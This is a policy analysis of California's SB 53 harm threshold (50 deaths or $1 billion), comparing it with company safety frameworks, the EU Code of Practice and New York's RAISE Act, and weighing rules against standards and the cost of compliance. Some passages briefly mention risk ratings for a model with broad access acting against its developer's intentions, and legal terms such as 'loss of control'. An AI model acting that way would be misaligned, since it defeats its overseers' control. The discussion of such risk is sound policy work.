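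Anthropic once used figures much like OpenAI's. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of catastrophe, and counted only harm that a model directly caused and that wouldn't have occurred without it. The current version has dropped those figures from its definition. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

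In its June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended that Congress adopt California's definition, though the company uses a different one in its own work. The two choices are compatible, because a law that binds every frontier developer needs a line that outsiders can check, while a single company can choose to concentrate on larger harms. But the legal number has little bearing on the policy Anthropic describes as its own view of best practice.

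Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, also uses the phrase "severe harm". The company looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm, then sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of it. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement of the previous version in April 2026 to add "Tracked Capability Levels", which deal with less extreme risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new levels an improvement but argues that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

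Meta and xAI also have frameworks, and both are among the twelve companies with published policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An evaluation of all twelve provides the best evidence of how precisely Meta and xAI define the risk they will accept.

### The December 2025 evaluation

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They published a score for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons.

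The scores were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Its lowest score among the four groups of criteria would have been 39 percent, for analyzing and evaluating risk.

One criterion in that group bears directly on the harm threshold. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as both a probability and a severity. For example, a company might say it will accept no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. All twelve companies, including Meta and xAI, scored below 25 percent on this criterion. Many had relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

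SB 53 specifies only the severity of harm, and it may discourage developers from specifying a tolerable probability. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that published a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would give the attorney general a specific limit to enforce. A breach is much harder to prove if the company promises only to keep risk "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

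These scores call for caution because the evaluators measured what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. They did the work at SaferAI, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the risk management proposal on which they based the criteria. A company could fairly object that it never agreed to that standard. The evaluation also came out a month before SB 53 took effect, so it covers the frameworks before the law could have changed them much.

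California still has some influence over how specific frameworks become. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), lists the level of detail among the early design choices that will shape the state's approach for years. The report presents the law as a way to produce evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. An official can check whether a trial really produced a score of 63 percent, but if a framework never connects that score to a chance of harming more than 50 people, it contains no claim about the harm threshold for the official to verify.

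### Assessments since January 2026

The frameworks, system cards and risk reports that developers have published since SB 53 took effect appear to contain no casualty or dollar estimate for a particular model. Unpublished estimates may exist. Anthropic says in its February risk report that it "sometimes" makes rough estimates of expected damages when it decides which threats to prioritize, and at other times reasons informally. Its public reports have redactions, and the summaries about internal use that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services are not public.

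When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it said the new risk reports would "quantify risk" across its deployed models. The overall ratings in the first report were all in words, from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. A reader can't tell from these whether Anthropic means one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

Outsiders have found it hard to check such ratings. METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report on models that could automate research and development. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. METR and Anthropic both called the risk "very low", but without a number it is hard to know whether they meant the same thing.

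In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, a model with a lot of access acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the new rating and attributed it to greater uncertainty after those incidents. In the August report, Anthropic also wrote the expected harm from misalignment as a formula of sorts, with several terms factored into probabilities, but it rated the terms in words, so nobody can multiply them together.

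Nothing in these public explanations suggests that the figures of 50 people or $1 billion moved a risk up or down. Anthropic has revised two of its capability thresholds since SB 53 took effect, the one for novel weapons in May and the one for automated research in July. Both times it said it wanted to track the threat better, and it didn't mention a legal definition.

The law has produced new documents, and it may have widened the range of risks that some companies formally assess. Human-directed cyberattacks are the most likely addition. They are not one of the four risk categories in Anthropic's February report, but Anthropic includes cyber offense in its compliance framework. A cyberattack that destroyed $1 billion of property would reach the threshold in SB 53, though it would be far too small to destabilize global systems. But the threshold is probably not the only reason Anthropic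 included cyber offense. SB 53 mentions cyberattacks by name, Anthropic wrote the framework to satisfy other regulations as well, and Anthropic says much of the content came from practices it had followed for years.

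## Does a number make the duty clearer for developers and courts?

People who want a number in the law usually want certainty. If a statute sets the threshold at "more than 50 people", a developer shouldn't have to guess what a court will count as a catastrophe, and an official has less room to broaden the term.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the best-known analysis of when a specific rule, such as a numeric limit, works better than a general standard. It compares what rules and standards cost the people who write, follow and enforce them. Numeric harm thresholds do less well in that comparison than speed limits.

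### What a rule costs and when it pays

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards mainly by whether legislators work out what a law requires in advance or leave much of that work to a court. Rules tend to take more effort to create, while standards take more effort to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the court. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law requires when they can easily find out what that is, so a rule may also change behavior more.

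Rules suit conduct that recurs often. Suppose a rule costs W more to write than a standard, but saves an average of s each time a developer or court applies it. If they apply it n times, the rule saves more than its extra cost when n × s is greater than W. Speed limits pass this test easily because millions of drivers use them every day.

Developers have to apply the definition even if no catastrophe ever occurs, so n, the number of times it is used, can be well above zero. If ten large developers each released four new models a year, they would use the definition for 40 releases, and perhaps another 40 times for their quarterly summaries to the state. That is enough to make a rule worth writing if each use saves a lot of work.

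Few companies have to apply the duty, and they still do so rarely. Soon after SB 53 was signed, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded its compute threshold (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). A standard makes every company pay its own lawyers to interpret the same vague word. That is a serious waste when a standard applies to millions of drivers, but much less of one when it applies to ten companies that already employ plenty of lawyers.

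Much of the drafting work on SB 53 went into the wording around its numeric harm threshold. The version that a California State Assembly committee analyzed in July 2025 counted damage to "rights in money or property", a phrase that legislators had replaced by September. Keeping the rule up to date also takes work. According to the committee's second analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, so a change now needs a new bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks California can manage this because its legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, but warns that Congress can take years to amend a law even when its members agree.

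Spending more on W would not necessarily have produced a better number. Highway officials can compare crashes at 55 and 65 miles per hour, but legislators had no record of AI catastrophes to study. When lawmakers know this little, Kaplow's reasoning supports writing a standard and letting courts decide what it requires as cases arrive. But the first case might arrive after thousands of people had died, and the company responsible might be unable to pay for the harm. A rule set in advance may therefore be better, even if lawmakers have little evidence for the number they choose.

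### Forecasting a number of victims

A numeric harm threshold is least like a speed limit in how much work it saves each time it is used. A driver can just look at the speedometer, while a developer has to forecast how many people an accident would hurt, and the forecast may cover a wide range.

Suppose a developer's experts estimate that one possible accident would kill or seriously injure 30 people. They are 90 percent sure that the number would be between about 5 and 200, which is not a wide range for something nobody has seen. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 33 percent chance that the accident would harm more than 50 people. A second team has equally wide uncertainty but a middle estimate of 60, which raises the chance to about 56 percent. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the legal threshold of 50, but both teams think the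 accident could easily exceed it.

Suppose the accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given year. The yearly chance of harm above the threshold is then about 1 in 3,000 for the first team and 1 in 1,800 for the second. The developer has to assess the risk only if those chances are "material", and the figure of 50 people does not help decide whether they are.

The number is much more useful after an accident, when investigators can count the victims. A developer has 15 days to report a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the count helps it tell whether one has. But if the count rose from 48 on the tenth day to 53 on the twentieth because some of the injured had got worse, the developer and the state might disagree about when the 15 days began.

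Some legal scholars would rely much more on the actual harm. In a commentary on SB 1047, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, argued for strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. It wanted companies to focus on making their systems safe instead of checking boxes so that the attorney general can't prove a violation. A court applying strict liability would not have to decide what the developer should have foreseen, and it would not need a threshold, because victims could sue whether there were ten of them or a thousand. The court would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm. The company would also have to be able to pay, and a standard has the same problem with very large disasters.

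### What a court would have to decide

A court hearing a case under SB 53 might not have to count how many people were harmed. The attorney general could sue a large developer for failing to publish a framework or for violating the one it published. In the second case, the judge would mostly compare the developer's conduct with its own framework.

The threshold could matter more if a developer announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk and the attorney general called this false. But SB 53 excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. The judge would therefore again be applying a standard, by asking whether the company's forecast was reasonable.

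A standard can be fairly predictable if courts have used it for long enough. An earlier version of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Critics said developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use could be catastrophic, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* points out that the bill expressly did not require full or practical certainty, but legislators still changed the wording to "reasonable care". Courts have long applied reasonable care to doctors, drivers and manufacturers, so a lawyer may find it easier to advise on than a new numeric test.

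Courts could also borrow from older cases to interpret SB 53's vague words. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger is "material" to investors depends on both its probability and its size. If California's courts read "material" the same way, a developer could not ignore a disaster merely because it was unlikely. For "materially contribute", they might look to negligence law, where the state's courts already ask whether someone's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing harm. Neither comparison is exact, because investors want to know about good news as well as bad, and negligence cases usually concern harm that has already happened. Developers can't be sure a court would accept either one.

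### Neil Chilson's objection

While SB 53 was still before the legislature, Neil Chilson, a lawyer and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, wrote in *More on SB 53* (2025) that the definition "falls short" and urged legislators to fix its "fundamental mischaracterization of risk". He also complained that the bill relied on vague terms, such as "loss of control", "deceptive techniques" and "no meaningful human oversight".

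Chilson worried about how these terms would affect employment disputes. An employee who expected to lose their job could report a danger, claim retaliation, and ask a court to stop the dismissal. The employee would need only "reasonable cause", and a vague danger is easy to allege, so he thought a weak claim could delay a dismissal for months and push the company to settle. He proposed requiring employees to first show some link between their report and the company's action against them.

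A number rules out many cases. An employee may believe that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, that a hiring tool is biased, or that a model helped someone steal $20 million from a bank. These are real problems, but none of them is a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and the company's lawyer can show that without a forecast. The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" matters less if the employee also has to point to a possible incident with more than 50 victims or more than $1 billion in property damage.

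This reply works best for harms far from the threshold. With forecasts as uncertain as those in the earlier example, an accident has less than a 5 percent chance of exceeding 50 victims if the middle estimate is below about 8, and more than a 95 percent chance if it is above about 330. Between those estimates, experts can reasonably disagree about whether the harm would exceed the threshold. It is therefore clear which side of the threshold minor accidents and pandemics fall on, but much less clear for a chemical leak or an attack on a hospital's computers.

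The threshold also doesn't clarify "loss of control," one of Chilson's examples. Developers must report injuries from loss of control even if there is only one victim, so the number doesn't help them decide what the phrase means. His objection is therefore right about part of the law, but it is a better argument for defining such terms than for removing the threshold.

Employees also face uncertainty. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the definition of catastrophic risk relatively broad, but says the law doesn't clearly define which employees may report such a risk. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests a good lawyer could argue that some contractors are included. A contract engineer might be confident that a model could help kill thousands of people but not know whether the law would protect an engineer who said so. Companies can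 pay for advice on such questions much more easily than the engineer can.

### No required level of safety

Unlike a speed limit, SB 53's threshold doesn't set a limit on how much risk developers may take. This is the main objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wrote in November 2025 that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

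The group also argued that the law sets no minimum for what companies must promise. In its view, a developer could publish a framework admitting that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply, and a developer that had promised more could later drop the promise by publishing a new framework.

This seems right as a reading of the law, with some qualifications. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that a company that changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must follow the old one until then. A large developer that announced it was doing nothing would probably alarm its customers and give future plaintiffs useful evidence. These are reasons to expect better behavior, but SB 53 doesn't allow fines for promising too little.

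Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred New York's original RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. Under that version, developers would have known how large a harm had to be to count, but not how much risk of it was unreasonable. They have more certainty under the replacement, mainly because they no longer have to judge how much risk is unreasonable.

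Supporters of SB 53 can answer that disclosure has to come first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says that governments need to know what developers' systems can do, and how developers handle catastrophic risks, to track and respond to those risks. Legislators could later use the published frameworks to write a minimum standard. But Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) compares SB 53 with nuclear regulation, which relies on inspections, safety committees and quality assurance programs, and concludes that California's law is not enough for a technology the state regards as potentially catastrophic.

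The outside verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would partly address the objection, because a large developer could no longer be the only judge of its own safeguards. However, the bill gives the verifiers no numeric limit on acceptable risk.

### The EU's approach

The European Union regulates many of the same companies without a numeric threshold for casualties or financial damage. Its AI Act (2024) defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Act does use a number to decide which models it covers, since it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough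 to qualify.

Taken alone, that definition is much vaguer than California's. Companies get more detail from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that they can use to show compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. A developer wondering whether to assess cyberattacks can check the list instead of estimating the number of victims or deciding whether a human would be supervising the model. For these four risks, the list gives developers more certainty than California's number does.

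Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, where the vague definition matters again. For example, neither the Act nor the Code gives companies a figure for how many people a model would have to mislead about their health before the effect counted as significant.

The Code addresses the question SB 53 leaves open by requiring signatories to set and justify criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The criteria include measurable tiers based on what a model can do (in effect, capability thresholds), and signatories must leave a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable under those criteria.

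Setting their own criteria gives developers flexibility, but the European Commission's AI Office may not agree that those criteria are strict enough. A company that misjudges what "acceptable" means could be fined under the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $900 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

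In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, nevertheless asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described this as a request to ignore California's rules by following looser ones. But the Code is stricter than SB 53 on release, because signatories commit to holding back a model whose risks they find unacceptable, and SB 53 doesn't require this. The final law lets the state accept equivalent federal rules for incident reporting, but not the EU Code. A company that operates in both California and the EU has to work with both definitions.

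Suppose a developer finds a 1-in-500 yearly chance that its model will help someone carry out a chemical attack with about 60 victims. In California, the company's lawyers have to decide whether 1 in 500 is material and whether the forecast of 60 is reliable enough to act on. If they decide the risk counts, the company must assess it and publish a summary, but it can still release the model if its own framework allows that. The public then knows that the company considered the risk, but not what level of risk would have stopped the release.

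A developer that has signed the EU Code must assess the risk of chemical weapons because they are on the Code's list, whether it expects 6 victims or 60. The harder step is deciding whether the risk is acceptable and defending that decision to the AI Office. The AI Office can challenge the decision, but people in Europe can't know in advance what level of risk it will accept, and two companies may set different limits for the same danger.

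## Does a high threshold keep attention on catastrophe and spare small firms?

Supporters of laws like SB 53 often praise them for being narrow. This can mean that developers and officials should spend their limited time on the worst outcomes, or that small companies should be spared the cost of complying. The harm threshold has some bearing on the first aim but very little on the second, because the coverage thresholds usually exempt small companies regardless of how many people their models could hurt.

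### Concentrating effort on the worst outcomes

Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that most AI companies would not have to change much to comply with it, because it dealt with only "a small set of very severe risks". The economist Will Rinehart quotes and disputes this argument in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It expected the bill to formalize what the leading developers already did, and worried that without a legal duty, competition would tempt them to cut back on safety and disclosure.

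The case for focusing on catastrophe depends on effort being scarce. Suppose a safety team has 2,000 hours to study a new model and a list of 20 ways it could do harm, four of which could hurt more than 50 people. If the team divides its time evenly, each scenario gets 100 hours. If it studies only the worst four, each gets 500. Whether that is better depends on what the team would find in the extra 400 hours per scenario, and on how long it takes to sort the list. If forecasting the number of victims took 50 hours per scenario, sorting all 20 would take half the team's time.

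Narrow criteria have better support in incident reporting. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because reporting systems in other fields had sometimes used criteria so broad that they risked "drowning signal in noise". It also wanted agencies to review the reports often, and suggested that legislators consider letting the agencies widen the criteria.

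California took the first part of this advice but did not give its Office of Emergency Services the power to widen the criteria. New York went further. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, and from 2028 its annual reports must include any changes to the law that it recommends. In principle, the department could recommend a different harm threshold.

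In risk assessment, the figure of 50 people probably focuses attention less than the accompanying list of weapons, unsupervised crimes and loss of control. Signatories to the EU Code get a similar focus from a list with no number. OpenAI was already concentrating on much bigger disasters, so the legal threshold adds smaller events to the ones it was watching. If focus mattered most, a number well above 50 would be better, but California's legislators halved theirs during the summer of 2025.

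### The fear that a narrow law would grow

OpenAI was more worried about what a narrow law might become. It warned lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970 looked like a simple requirement to check that development would not harm the environment, but Albergotti blames it for long legal battles that have made it hard for the state to do much of anything, including build housing.

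CEQA's reach grew partly for reasons that don't apply to SB 53. CEQA's test is whether a project may have a "significant effect on the environment", which courts can interpret broadly. In 1972, the California Supreme Court held that the act covered private projects needing a government permit, as well as public works. Neighbors and advocacy groups can also sue to enforce it. Courts would find it much harder to stretch SB 53's threshold of "more than 50 people", and only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under that law.

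The fear has more support when applied to legislators, who can still amend a law. The California Legislature wrote in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." In *More on SB 53*, Neil Chilson read this as nearly an admission that the exemption for small companies was provisional, and advised them to plan for losing it. He also predicted that if large companies commonly customized other developers' models, California would try to regulate those companies too.

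New York has since cut back its duties, while Illinois has added duties beyond California's and the FRONTIER Act would add more, all with practically the same harm threshold. Legislators can still attach heavier duties to a fixed number, although the number may stop courts from gradually widening the definition of a catastrophe.

### Which threshold exempts a small firm

An imaginary company with 60 employees and $20 million in revenue sells an AI model for planning chemistry experiments. Its engineers worry that the model could give a terrorist expert-level help with a nerve agent, which kills or seriously injures 200 people in one scenario and 10 in another. SB 53's requirements for the company depend on how much computing power it used for training and whether a richer business owns the company, because the revenue test includes affiliates.

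| Training compute | Revenue, including affiliates | Must it assess the 200-victim risk? | Must it assess the 10-victim risk? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^26 operations | $20 million | No | No | None |
| Below 10^26 operations | $2 billion, after a takeover | No | No | None |
| Above 10^26 operations | $20 million | No | No | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protections |
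| Above 10^26 operations | $2 billion, after a takeover | Yes | No | The same duties, plus a published framework, summaries of risk assessments and reports on internal use |

The harm threshold affects what the company must study only in the last row. If the model is below the compute threshold, the number of possible victims is irrelevant. If the model is above it but the company has little revenue, the company publishes a short report with basics such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

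The harm threshold still matters a little to the company in the third row, because the company would have to report the 200-victim attack if it happened. It would not have to report the 10-victim attack, assuming nobody had stolen or tampered with the model and the company had not lost control of it.

If legislators deleted only the harm threshold, the company would still have no duties in the first two rows. In the third it would have more incidents to report, and in the fourth it would also have to assess the 10-victim risk. If they deleted only the coverage thresholds, the company would need a framework and risk assessments however small its model was. It might conclude that the model couldn't contribute to a catastrophe, but only after examining it.

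Most companies that use AI are even less likely to fall under these duties because they never train a large model. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that under New York's law, a company that only uses, licenses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. California's text is less clear about companies that modify a model. It counts the computing power for "the original training run" together with any later fine-tuning, so a startup that spends $10,000 adapting another developer's very large model might worry that the whole total counts as its own. Chilson thinks it doesn't, because a frontier developer must have used the computing power itself, and that seems the better reading.

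The revenue test also takes effect late, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. It might release several models before then.

### Revenue as a sign of danger

Chilson's main objection to the revenue test is that a model trained with 10^26 operations is just as dangerous if a lean startup trained it, so legislators who worry about what models can do have no reason to exempt one because its owner has low sales. He thinks the risks are small and that SB 53's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of any size, so he doesn't want California to regulate startups more heavily.

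Chilson also objects that the test counts revenue from every part of a business. About 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them would become a large frontier developer by training a single model above the compute threshold, so the test slightly discourages them from training one. He concedes that nearly all would license a model anyway because building one is expensive and difficult.

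He also gives the case for the exemption. Compliance programs are expensive, so a law that applied to all developers could protect the biggest from competition, and exempting smaller ones might encourage new companies to attempt very large training runs. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the revenue test in July 2025, it similarly said that it wanted "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

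A month earlier, the working group had published advice on choosing coverage thresholds. It described four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (such as its revenue or number of employees), the resources used to make the model (such as training compute), the model's performance on evaluations, and its impact (such as the number of users). It mainly recommended matching the threshold to its purpose. A state that wants to encourage startups might exempt companies with few employees or low revenue, while one that wants to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities might sort models by their scores on tests of those abilities.

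The working group also asked how early a developer can know that a law applies to it, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but evaluation results are available only after the model exists, which is too late for rules about how to train it.

The working group warned against generic thresholds based on company size. It used the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example to show that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model. It also warned against using compute alone, which is a poor predictor of risk, and suggested using it as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look.

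SB 53 uses compute to identify powerful models and revenue to spare startups. Each test suits its purpose fairly well, but together they leave out companies with a powerful model and little revenue. Anthropic defended the exemption by saying that smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models". That is true of small companies in general, but the revenue test only affects those that have already trained a model above the compute threshold. Anthropic called that threshold an acceptable starting point and warned that it might miss some powerful models.

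The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test to address some of this. According to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on development over the previous three years. A "very large" one, which would need a licensed verifier, has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

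These tests sort companies differently from California's. A bank with $20 billion in revenue that spent $200 million training one model above 10^26 operations would count as large in California but not under the federal bill. The reverse would be true of a laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending.

King supports the tiers because they reserve the most intensive checks for the developers that pose the most risk. But he points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything and still not count as very large, so he would count a developer as very large if it met either test. He also criticizes the bill for letting officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, because better algorithms may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

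### What compliance costs

The case for exempting small developers depends on how much compliance would cost them, and the available estimates are rough. Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the original RAISE Act and estimate the work for one frontier developer. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. New York has since narrowed the act, so the current version may take less work.

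Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a similar duty, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the CCIA replied that this was far too low. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three language models for the same estimate and got first-year figures of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours.

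Rinehart acknowledges how unreliable such figures are. He cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one federal paperwork estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Even the highest estimate, 2,810 hours, is a small burden for a company near the revenue threshold. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers that economists used in an official study of California's privacy rules, those hours would cost about $283,000, or less than 0.06 percent of $500 million. For the imaginary chemistry company, the same amount would be 1.4 percent of revenue, a significant expense.

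But that company would face these costs only if it had trained a model above 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimated that such a run would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. A company that can raise $70 million for one training run can presumably find another $283,000. The cost argument is therefore weaker for companies that need the revenue test than for those the compute threshold already exempts.

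It could get stronger as computing gets cheaper, because companies with much less money will be able to cross 10^26 operations. The hours above may also leave out the most expensive work, such as laboratory trials and outside evaluators. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any particular test, so a small developer could describe a modest program, but its customers and investors might expect something closer to what the biggest companies do.

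Raising the harm threshold would not save covered companies much of this work. A large developer's framework has to address the same ten topics, from cybersecurity to internal governance, whether the threshold is 50 victims or 500. In New York, large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the new oversight office's costs, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Neither duty depends on how much harm their models could do.

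### Evidence from French firms

Chilson also warned that size thresholds can discourage companies from growing, citing France, where many labor laws take effect at 50 employees. At that size, a firm must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, establish a profit-sharing plan, and report its labor contracts to the government in detail.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what this costs. The share of firms with n employees normally follows a power law, falling smoothly in rough proportion to n^(−β), where β is a constant. France had more firms with 49 employees than this pattern predicts, and fewer just above 50. Beyond that gap, the share followed the same power law multiplied by a constant T, which was less than 1.

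This drop is evidence that the laws' cost rises with every worker. A one-time cost of reaching 50 employees would explain the bunching at 49 and the gap, but it would not shrink the firms far above the threshold. Garicano and colleagues calculated from the size of the drop that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that labor laws applying only to firms with 50 or more employees cost the French economy 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most and large firms lost somewhat less, while small firms gained because they paid lower wages without having to follow the laws.

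Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, challenged this. The tax records give the number of employees each employer declared. When Askenazy and colleagues counted employees from social security records instead, the peak at 49 disappeared. They concluded that many employers had understated their size to avoid the rules, with little risk of punishment, and that the economic cost was probably smaller than earlier studies had found. The question is not entirely settled, because Garicano and colleagues had also tried social security data and reported results similar to those from the tax records.

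Little of the French estimate applies to SB 53's revenue test. The French study covered about 200,000 manufacturing firms, while only a few companies have trained models above 10^26 operations, so nobody could detect bunching just below $500 million. The cost of crossing the threshold is also much lower relative to company size. For a developer with a $200 million payroll, the French rules would act like a tax of $4.6 million a year, about 16 times the $283,000 estimate. A fast-growing AI company would lose far more by turning away customers than by complying. Garicano and colleagues suggested that similar rules might do less damage in the United States, where wages are more flexible.

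The finding about false declarations is more relevant, especially to the compute threshold. A company's revenue appears in its accounts and tax returns, but outsiders can't easily check how much computing power it used unless they monitor the data centers. The working group noted that newer techniques, such as training a model on another model's outputs, make the total harder to calculate. It also warned that a law may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them, and cited widespread noncompliance with an earlier New York law on AI.

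California's Department of Technology must consider this in its yearly review of the coverage thresholds, because it has to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify.

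## Are the figures arbitrary?

Legislators gave reasons for California's coverage thresholds. In the July 2025 version of SB 53, they wrote that a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. That month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a revenue test of $100 million and pointed out that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure. But neither the committee nor the groups whose letters it printed explained why a catastrophe should start at 50 people or $1 billion.

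### The reasons on record

The committee lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 in amendments attached to its analysis for the July 16 hearing. It spent several pages explaining the other main amendments, such as outside audits, tiered penalties and faster reporting of dangerous incidents, but didn't mention this one. The only description that could cover it is "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", which doesn't fit a change that brings more accidents into the definition.

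The committee came closest to giving a reason when the threshold was still 100 people or $1 billion. It wrote that this "high threshold" would capture only "the most dire situations". That is a reason to choose a high number, but it would justify 1,000 people equally well. The committee's September analysis, written when the figure was 50, has a similar passage without that sentence.

The committee also presented the definition as a way to follow the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. That focus helps explain the list of things a model must have done, because the committee argued that each of them used to require expert knowledge. It doesn't explain the figures, because someone who knows that a model adds 10 expected deaths a year still doesn't know how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

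Two obvious explanations for the committee's change from 100 to 50 don't fit the dates. Legislators can't have chosen 50 to match New York, whose bill used 100 at the time. They also weren't making up for the removal of the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which had let the harm from several related events count together, because those words were still in the text when the committee changed the number.

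The committee also never explained why SB 53 set its dollar threshold at $1 billion, twice the $500 million in SB 1047. It described SB 1047 at length in both analyses but didn't mention that bill's threshold.

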